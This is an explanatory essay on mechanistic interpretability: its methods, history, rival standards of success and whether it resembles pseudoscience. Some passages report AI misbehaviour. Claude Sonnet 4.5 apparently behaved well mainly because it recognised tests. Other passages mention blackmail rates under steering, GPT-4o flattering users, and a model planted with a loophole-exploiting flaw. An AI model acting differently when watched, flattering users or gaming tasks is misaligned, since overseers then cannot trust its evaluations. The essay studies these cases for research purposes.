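# Mechanistic interpretability: its claims, its standards of evidence and the charge of pseudoscience

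## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and how

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that cause it. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train these networks on data, using an automatic procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve. Nobody designs the method that a network ends up using, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what it is.

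*How do LLMs recall currencies* (2026), an informal walkthrough, gives the open language model Qwen3-4B the words "the currency ticker of the country containing Medellín is". The model continues with "COP", the code for the Colombian peso, although the prompt never names Colombia. The network might get from the city to the country and then from the country to the peso, or it might have memorised which currency code tends to appear near which city. Both would produce the same output, so researchers have to find out whether any part of the network tracks the country, and whether the answer depends on that part.

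### What a transformer computes

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The weights don't change after training, but the activations change with every input.

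Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form meant for people who want to reverse-engineer such a model. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each token has its own running total, called the residual stream, which starts as this vector. Every later layer reads from the total and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final step converts the total at the last token into a score for every possible next token. In the example, "COP" gets the top score.

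The layers in between are of two kinds. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. If x_j is the vector at position j, a head adds to position i the sum over j of A_ij · W_O W_V x_j. The numbers A_ij determine which positions the head draws on, and the matrices W_O and W_V determine what information it moves. Attention heads must carry whatever the network computed at "Medellín" to the final "is", where it makes its prediction. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process each position separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

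Researchers can inspect all of this exactly, but it still does not explain much. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, says that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see. For example, someone can't learn anything about Colombia from the fact that a certain weight equals 0.013. Elhage and colleagues compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, where every instruction is present but the names and structure that made the source code readable are gone. The residual stream adds another difficulty. One could rotate its coordinates, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect the 400th number in the list to mean anything by itself.

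### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers therefore need better units of analysis than single numbers. Most use the vocabulary of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The basic unit is the feature, which the essay's glossary defines broadly as any function that assigns one number to each input. The glossary calls a feature meaningful if it responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In later use, "feature" usually means a property of the input that the network represents internally, and the field has not agreed on a stricter definition.

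Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. In InceptionV1, for instance, each neuron in one family responds to curves at a different angle. A Colombia feature in a language model would be a direction along which activations are high when the text is about Colombia and low otherwise.

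Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to distinguish 25 possible relationships using a single weight.

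The best-known explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping sets of neurons. Olah and colleagues arrived at it by studying a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars. They found no car neuron in the next layer, where the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They suggested that the network saves neurons this way, and can do so because it rarely has to tell a car from a dog at the same place in an image.

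Two neurons could represent three features. Their activations define a point on a plane, and the features are given directions 120 degrees apart. To recover a feature, a later neuron measures how far the point lies along that feature's direction. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, the measurement is 1 for that feature and −½ for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the original values are recovered exactly. When two features are active together at that strength, each measures ½ instead of 1. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Larger layers can fit many more features per neuron, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles but exponentially many at nearly right angles. Researchers disagree about how far real networks do this.

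A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. A simple example is the car detector in InceptionV1, whose weights connect it to window features at the top of its field of view and wheel features at the bottom. In language models, the standard example involves induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they find an earlier "A", attend to the token that followed it, and raise the score of "B". A circuit for the currency question would run from "Medellín" to a representation of Colombia, and from there to "COP". Researchers judge a proposed circuit partly by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour.

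### Observing and intervening

Researchers can gather evidence about a part of a model in two ways, and much of the argument over this field is about the difference between them. The first is to observe when the part is active. Suppose a direction in Qwen3-4B seems to track the country in currency questions. A researcher can run thousands of texts through the model, select those on which the direction is most active, and check whether they all concern Colombia.

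Researchers can study activations more systematically with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to detect a property from the activations. They train it on labeled examples, such as texts that do and do not concern Colombia. If the probe sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information about the property. The researcher has to decide in advance which property to look for.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the original one as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their SAE approximates each activation vector x as

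x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant vector, each d_i is a direction in the dictionary and f_i(x) is the strength of item i on this input. The strengths come from one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately and penalises it for the total size of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. The dictionary that the team studied most closely had 4,096 items, eight for every neuron, and others ran to 131,072. Nothing in the procedure supplies names. People (or other language models) read the texts on which an item is active and then write a label such as "Colombia".

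None of this shows that the network uses what the researcher has found. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes the point that grammatical information a researcher can decode from a model need not play any causal role in its predictions. The Colombia direction might be a by-product that no later layer uses, and the model might arrive at "peso" through a different computation.

The other way is to interfere with the model's parts. The simplest method is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part, often by setting it to zero, and checking how the output changes. Researchers also strengthen or weaken parts. Given a prompt about Manchester, Qwen3-4B predicts "GBP", the code for the British pound. If researchers drive its United Kingdom features negative and switch on its India features, it predicts "INR", the code for the Indian rupee. Well-chosen prompts can narrow down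 what a part does. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) used prompts about China's capital, currency and language, suppressed the component for China and amplified the one for Nigeria. If the suppressed component represents China rather than just the yuan, all three answers should change, not only the one about currency.

Activation patching replaces values inside a model with others that the model has computed. In the version that *Input swap graphs* describes, a researcher gives one part of the network the value it would have on a different input and lets the rest run normally. For the currency question, the researcher would record the value of the part thought to represent the country while the model reads the Manchester prompt, insert that value while the model reads the Medellín prompt, and see whether the answer changes from "COP"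 to "GBP".

The method can separate things that always occur together in ordinary text. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) applied it to word translation and changed the concept being translated and the output language independently. The method can also show when a step happens. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied two-step questions, like the one about Medellín, and found that models identify the intermediate item in early layers and answer the question in later ones. Sometimes the second step seems to start too late, after the layers that hold the needed fact. When the researchers copied an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one, at least one placement produced the right answer in up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong.

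### From image models to language models, and back to neurons

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021, beginning with *Zoom In*. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier and were facing growing scepticism at the time.

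Several of the people involved moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues covered transformers with at most two layers and left out MLP layers, because the team had had much less success understanding them. The obstacle was the polysemantic neurons in those layers, and sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way around it. The commentary *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* recounts how Anthropic, after the 2023 results on a one-layer model, scaled the method up to Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, and located millions of concepts in it.

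In 2026 some researchers went back to studying single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do. In October Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and inneratom-ai (2026) published a rebuttal, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to decompose networks completely into understandable parts, but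 Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety within about 18 months.

### Who and what the word "mechanistic" covers

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that discovers causal mechanisms inside the network that explain how inputs lead to outputs. Ablation and patching can meet this standard, unlike a list of texts that activate a neuron. Some researchers want to require a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude even induction heads because they explain only part of that path. A broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals.

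The remaining uses define the term by who does the research. One covers whatever comes out of a particular community, which formed around the Circuits thread and drew many of its members from people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 that community published mostly on blogs and forums. Academics who study language processing had been analysing the insides of language models since at least 2016, using probes, neuron studies and causal interventions. Some of them complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many of these academics have since adopted the label because students and funders like it, so in its widest use the term covers all interpretability research.

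The boundaries of mechanistic interpretability can be odd. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for the technique.

The force of a criticism of "the field" depends on which meaning of mechanistic interpretability the critic has in mind. The causal standard excludes purely correlational studies, so the complaint that the field's findings are mere correlations fails under that definition. The complaint is stronger against the work people publish under the name, since Saphra and Wiegreffe note that current work rarely refers to causality. A complaint about forum posts and neglected literature concerns a community's habits and leaves open whether any given circuit is real. Defenders can also switch between meanings, for instance by answering a charge against the community with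 a careful causal experiment from an academic group outside it.

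## What the field's researchers claim, and what would refute each claim

The strength of a criticism also depends on which claim it addresses. Researchers in this field make claims ranging from what one neuron detects to the prospect of understanding an entire model. A result that refutes one of these claims may not affect the others.

### The founding claims and the goals built on them

*Zoom In* makes three claims. First, features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. Second, weights connect features to form circuits. Third, analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim the essay calls universality. Olah and colleagues add that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits.

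Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating a strong version of an idea even if it might turn out to be as wrong as Schwann's third claim. They also meant their claims both as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to think about them. Only the descriptions can be false, since advice can at worst be unhelpful.

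In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a much larger goal. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at 3% or less.

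These goals depend on what it means to understand a network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat reverse engineering as identifying the roles of a network's components. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, which estimates that 100 to 200 people work on this full-time, describes the purpose as predicting how models will act in novel situations and modifying them safely. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression. On their account, understanding a phenomenon means having an explanation that is more concise than the observations and can be used to reproduce them or predict new ones. An explanation that makes predictions can be refuted if those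 predictions fail.

An early reader praised Olah and colleagues for making specific, concrete and testable claims. That description fits some of the field's claims, which can be sorted into four kinds, much better than others. A labelling claim is about what a part of a network represents. A circuit claim is about how several parts produce a behaviour. A whole-model claim is that researchers can understand an entire network. A usefulness claim is that what they learn about a network helps with some task.

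### Labels and circuits

Olah and colleagues tested the label "curve detector" in seven ways. Among other tests, they generated images from scratch to excite each neuron, and got curves. They looked at the photographs that excited it most, and found curves at the expected angle. They drew artificial curves with various angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and found that the neurons did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated an image, one detector's response gradually faded and the detector for the next angle began to respond.

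The other three tests used the network's weights. The researchers could read a procedure for detecting curves from the connections into these neurons. The neurons that used their output detected shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers built a replacement for the curve-detecting neurons by setting all the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

Any of these tests could have counted against the label, for example if the neurons had responded strongly to corners or a hand-built version had behaved differently. The essay acknowledges that the tests leave open whether some rare image of another kind also excites the neurons. The same methods can also refute a label, as when generated images showed that the neuron for cat faces also responds to cars.

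Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation in language models from Jacqueline Harding's work. Activations represent Colombia, for example, only if they carry information about it, which a probe can test. The model must also use that information, so removing it should make the model worse at the task. Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent, so copying them into a run about another country should make the model more likely to treat that country as Colombia. Failing any of these tests counts against labelling the activations "Colombia". A label based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly has not been checked by either of the last two tests, which are the causal ones.

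Labels can also be too vague to refute. One of Amodei's examples is a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". If the feature were active on a cheerful pop song, a researcher could count that as an error or decide that the song expresses discontent after all. To test the label properly, researchers have to decide beforehand which songs qualify.

In Amodei's example of a circuit, a model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". If that is how the model gets its answer, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". If the model still answered "Austin", it would be getting the answer some other way, and the proposed circuit would be wrong or at least incomplete.

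Researchers commonly ask three things of a circuit, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe. It should be faithful, it should be minimal, with no unnecessary parts, and it should be complete. If F measures performance on the task, C is the circuit and M the whole model, completeness requires that

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every set of parts K within the circuit. In other words, removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing about equally well. A large gap suggests that the model has a backup that the circuit leaves out.

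Failing one of these conditions counts against a circuit but does not automatically refute it, because the conditions conflict with one another and sometimes no circuit can meet all three. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points to another difficulty, self-repair. When researchers disable (ablate) one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the output may hardly change even though the disabled part normally matters. If an ablation has no effect, a defender of the circuit can therefore attribute this to self-repair, and only further experiments can show whether that explanation is right.

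The compact proofs approach is a much stricter test. Researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's accuracy on a task is at least some figure. Running the model on every possible input would also prove this, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. A shorter proof can guarantee nearly as high an accuracy only if the explanation captures the real mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this approach a gold standard, but nobody knows how to make it give informative guarantees for much larger models.

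### Whole models and practical uses

Claims about whole models are far harder to refute. Olah and colleagues claim that it is possible for people to understand features and circuits. A neuron that nobody can explain doesn't contradict this, because someone might explain it later. They had this experience with some neurons that baffled them at first but turned out to detect a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, which is a useful sign of an object's edge.

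Universality is easier to refute. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and a capable vision model without any would have been a clear counterexample for that feature. The general claim that different networks learn analogous features leaves open how similar two features must be to count as analogous, and how many exceptions are allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the results of later research on universality as mixed. Mixed results count against the claim that all networks converge on the same parts, but are compatible with the claim that many networks share some.

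Ayonrinde and Jaburi also try to state the assumption behind mechanistic interpretability, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Both forms would be in doubt if networks relied on what they call alien concepts, which no human could grasp even with good explanations and tools. They offer no argument that the principle is true, and leave it to others to define the class of intelligences it covers. Until someone does, any apparent counterexample could lie outside the class. They accept that disproving even the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider their direction.

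Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring understanding by replacing a model's activations with values simulated from the human explanations of its features, then checking how much worse the model performs. If researchers understood the network, it should perform about as well as before. By Gao's account, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures the field can think of. A claim that researchers already understand a whole language model would therefore fail. These results can't refute the claim that researchers will one day understand one, because that claim sets no deadline.

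Claims about usefulness often have the clearest tests. Amodei's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a set of models and seeing whether interpretability tools find most of them, although they would first have to agree on what counts as a model problem and how often the tools must succeed to count as reliable. Anthropic has run a small exercise of this kind. One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can contribute to an investigation, but showing that teams succeeded because of them would require a comparison with equally skilled teams that did not have them.

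Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers. The team found this to be largely false and then cut back its work on SAEs. Critics of the field say they want to see more researchers state predictions, test them and change their plans when the predictions fail.

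### Making falsifiability part of the definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability in a way that would rule out untestable work from the start. To be valid, an explanation must meet four conditions:

- It must be model-level, meaning that it is about the network itself. A study of the text that a chatbot writes while reasoning would not qualify.
- It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist inside the network and not just to convenient fictions.
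- It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- It must be falsifiable, meaning that it yields testable predictions.

They also ask for more than matching outputs. In the currency example, an explanation with Colombia as an intermediate step and one based on memorisation both predict "COP". Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. At most one of these two could therefore be fully faithful, so experiments can test between them.

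But defining the field this way doesn't rebut a charge about what researchers actually do. If a critic shows that a paper's claims rule nothing out, the paper isn't mechanistic interpretability under this definition, but it was still published under that name and may have persuaded people, so the critic's complaint stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare defining the field to the old philosophical problem of separating science from pseudoscience.

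The definition may also exclude too much. Olah and colleagues could read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights, but the circuit included many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Even this carefully studied example fails if a causal chain may have no gaps, and a definition that allows small gaps has to specify how small they must be.

Falsifiability is a low bar, since a claim can be falsifiable without anyone having tried to refute it. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore adds a list of virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is how probable the explanation makes the data researchers used to devise it, and fruitfulness is how probable it makes data they did not have at the time. Fruitfulness is the more demanding test, because an explanation can be accurate only because researchers adjusted it to fit the data they had.

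Another virtue, which the authors take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. They define it with the function

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the accuracy of explanation E and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this function, meaning that no small edit improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. Someone who can rescue an explanation from any awkward result with a cheap extra clause doesn't have one that is hard to vary.

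Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods against their list: clustering (sorting inputs or activations into groups), SAEs, circuits and compact proofs. All four pass on falsifiability, even clustering, which fails the causal condition. SAEs may be too easy to vary, because some of their features have little effect on what the model does and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuit studies do badly on unification, because researchers tend to explain one behaviour at a time and there are few general laws about which circuits a network should contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a catalogue of features to a biologist's list of beetle species that leaves out how the beetles evolved.

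These are two authors' judgements about methods, and they are little evidence of how often researchers using a method look for results that would prove them wrong.

### Two standards of success

The field's researchers disagree about what the work has to achieve. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. It now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which are problems on current models that have a measurable result and resemble something that matters for the safety of future models. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

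The Google DeepMind team argues that partial understanding of a model can be enough, and its main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model was behaving well because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what else was happening inside the model. The Google DeepMind team also warns that in such experiments it is hard to tell whether an intervention has removed awareness of the test or caused some side effect. Researchers would need to check this before treating 8% as the model's true rate.

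The team still seeks explanations. A proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction about a model, such as which small change to a prompt will stop it from acting deceptively. But the prediction should not be phrased purely in the field's own terms. The team considers it weak evidence that an SAE feature has causal effects and seems to represent test awareness. It is better evidence if steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. Even someone who doubts that features exist can check the second result.

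Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days that the ambitious programme was not dead. Gao compares full understanding to examining a program with a debugger, which can expose many wrong assumptions at once, rather than with print statements, which yield a few clues at a time. Understanding should also last longer than a fix that works for unknown reasons, which may stop working in the next model without warning.

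Gao's evidence of progress comes from circuits. In 2022 a well-known study needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and didn't attempt to explain the MLP layers. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also uses a somewhat stricter test of faithfulness, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value over the whole range of training text, not just over examples of the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, while the older study used an existing model. Neurons picked at random from the new models also make much less sense than those in the chosen circuits.

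One commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is unattainable because models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold. The commenter argued that answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, since being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. The commenter also could not see how settling for good approximate answers would differ from the pragmatic programme. Gao writes that full understanding might not be possible, but argues that the payoff would justify trying even if success is unlikely.

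This is a reasonable bet, but it would be hard to show that it had failed. Gao does suggest a way to judge progress, which is to value results on stricter measures even when the circuits look no more impressive than before. If scores on the strictest measures stayed at zero for years, researchers would have a reason to stop, although Gao doesn't say how many years. The pragmatic standard has the opposite weakness. Google DeepMind's team points out that a lie detector which only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do perfectly on a test full of such confessions and miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that if researchers must always beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever beat them, whether or not it produced any understanding.

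### Replies to sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford answers several objections from outside this dispute. One is that networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity. His reply shows that experiments on networks are easy to run, but not that a short explanation exists.

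Potts answers the complaint that interpretability has not improved AI systems with examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for tracing an image classifier's decisions to build the best image classifier of its time, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability. Under that definition, researchers can credit interpretability with a share of nearly every advance in AI, but those advances then provide little evidence about whether work on circuits or SAEs in particular has helped.

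Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, they did not use circuit analysis. Potts had no safety success to cite in August 2025. The work on Sonnet 4.5 may count as one, but Google DeepMind's team says it was not really mechanistic interpretability, because its main result was an application rather than an explanation.

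Potts also reminds discouraged researchers that people dismissed number theory as irrelevant until modern encryption relied on it. The comparison is weak because people forget the dismissed fields that stayed useless. But it suggests a better argument, which others in the field have made, that a young science should be judged first by its predictions and only later by its uses. Number theorists had proved theorems long before anyone used them, and Darwin's theory succeeded before it helped anyone breed better crops.

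That standard is easier for basic research to meet, but it is still demanding. The claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests meets it, because it implies that removing the direction should make the model comply. Google DeepMind's prediction about SAE classifiers also met it, and turned out to be wrong. The claim that neural networks can be understood does not yet meet it, because nobody has said what result would prove it false.

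## The case that the field resembles pseudoscience

Pseudoscience is work that looks like science but lacks its means of discovering errors. Mechanistic interpretability is open to the comparison because nobody knows how to refute its largest claim. However, it is hard to find a named critic who calls the field pseudoscience. The best-known critics say that its hypotheses are weak, its evidence is selective or its goal is out of reach, all of which can be true of a genuine science.

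The essay that comes closest to making the charge is *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026), which is about AI interpretability in general. Weatherby and colleagues write that interpretability "often appears closer to discredited work in psychometry" than to the deep research that Pope Leo XIV had called for in an encyclical the month before. They are referring to early twentieth-century research on intelligence. Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, which condenses the correlations among many measurements into a few underlying variables, and they assumed that one of these variables was a real thing called intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called this mistake reification. Factor analysis can extract a variable from any set of measurements, even a table of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers, so extracting one is not evidence that it is real.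 Weatherby and colleagues think that talk of a model's "internal representations" repeats the mistake, and they point out that researchers at different labs disagree about what these representations are and how to find them.

The comparison with Spearman suits sparse autoencoders (SAEs) best. An SAE returns a dictionary of features for any activations researchers train it on, whether or not the network uses those features. The comparison is weaker for experiments that intervene on the network, because Spearman could not raise a person's general intelligence and see which test scores rose. When researchers suppressed Qwen3-4B's United Kingdom features and switched on its India features, the model's answer changed from the pound to the rupee. This result would be surprising if the features were only statistical artefacts.

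### Popper, Lakatos and Laudan

Anyone who calls a field pseudoscience needs some account of what science is. The most familiar comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement has to rule out some possible observation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) opens with a sentence of his to this effect. Popper's favourite example of a theory that fails this test was Alfred Adler's psychology. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both acts by feelings of inferiority, since each man needed to prove that he dared to do it. No behaviour would have counted against the theory. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and the astronomers who measured this during the 1919 eclipse could have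 found a different value.

Popper also observed that a statement of the form "there is such a thing" can never be falsified, because however long people search, the thing might still turn up. "There is a way for people to understand this network" has that form. Popper still saw value in such ideas, and he credited ancient speculation about atoms with guiding science long before anyone could test it. He also thought that a theory could lose its scientific status. In his view, Marx's theory of history made testable predictions, and when they failed, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

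Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, thought that we should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a core of assumptions that scientists protect and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when results don't fit. Scientists in every programme have to make such adjustments. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts, as this one did, and degenerating if they only explain away old failures.

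In mechanistic interpretability, researchers can use self-repair as a patch of this kind when an ablation has no effect. The patch is progressive if they go on to predict correctly which parts will take over, and degenerating if they mention self-repair only when an ablation fails to have the expected effect. Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, and accepted that people may reasonably stay with one if they are honest about its record.

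Larry Laudan doubted that any test could separate science from pseudoscience. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), he pointed out that falsifiability counts any testable claim as scientific, even a false one such as the claim that the Earth is flat. A year earlier, after an Arkansas court ruled that creationism was not science, Laudan had objected that creationists do make testable claims about the age of the Earth, and that the problem with these claims is that they are false. He advised people to drop the word "pseudoscience" and ask how good the evidence is for each claim. Potts, who has seen several AI trends come and go, gives similar advice about interpretability. He thinks it wiser to "proceed claim by claim" than to dismiss an entire area.

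### The charge as an argument

No single critic makes the whole case, but a reader can assemble it from several of them. It has five premises:

1. The field's key terms have no agreed definition.
2. Researchers choose evidence that confirms their interpretations.
3. Their methods lack null baselines, which are cases with nothing to find, such as an untrained network, on which a sound method should report nothing.
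4. When a claim fails, researchers reword it.
5. Results do not accumulate, because each new method attracts enthusiasm, disappoints and gives way to another.

A field that fit this whole description would fail Popper's test in practice, even if some of its statements were falsifiable in principle, and Lakatos would call it a degenerating research programme.

### Vague terms and weak hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos, who were then at Facebook AI Research, give the clearest account of how a vague term protects a claim. They take one idea, that networks depend on neurons which respond selectively to particular features, and state it in four ways:

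- **Very weak:** feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function. Nobody can test this, because nobody knows what it would be like for them not to be the "foundation".
- **Weak:** if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. This could be false, but finding a few means little unless one knows how many would occur by chance.
- **Average:** if selectivity is necessary for accuracy, ablating selective neurons should make the network less accurate. This names an experiment and its outcome.
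- **Strong:** ablating neurons that are selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The last version is better than the others mainly because it includes a rival hypothesis, so either result of the experiment counts against one of two specific hypotheses.

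The founding claim of *Zoom In*, that features are the "fundamental units" of neural networks, is very weak on this ladder because "fundamental" is no easier to test than "foundation". The work on curve detectors is better, but most of its seven tests establish only that certain neurons exist and respond to curves, not how much the network's accuracy depends on them.

That gap matters because a neuron can be labelled correctly and still contribute little to what the network does. Leavitt and Morcos review experiments on class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response varies between classes of image such as dogs and cars. Morcos and colleagues had found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons generalised no better to new images, and sometimes worse. Ablation alone could not explain this, since it removes a neuron from a network that learned with it in place. Leavitt and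 Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. Most of the selectivity could be removed with little harm to performance, and some networks improved. The evidence from language was mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating others, while another team found that a network could judge sentiment almost as well after they removed its well-known "sentiment neuron".

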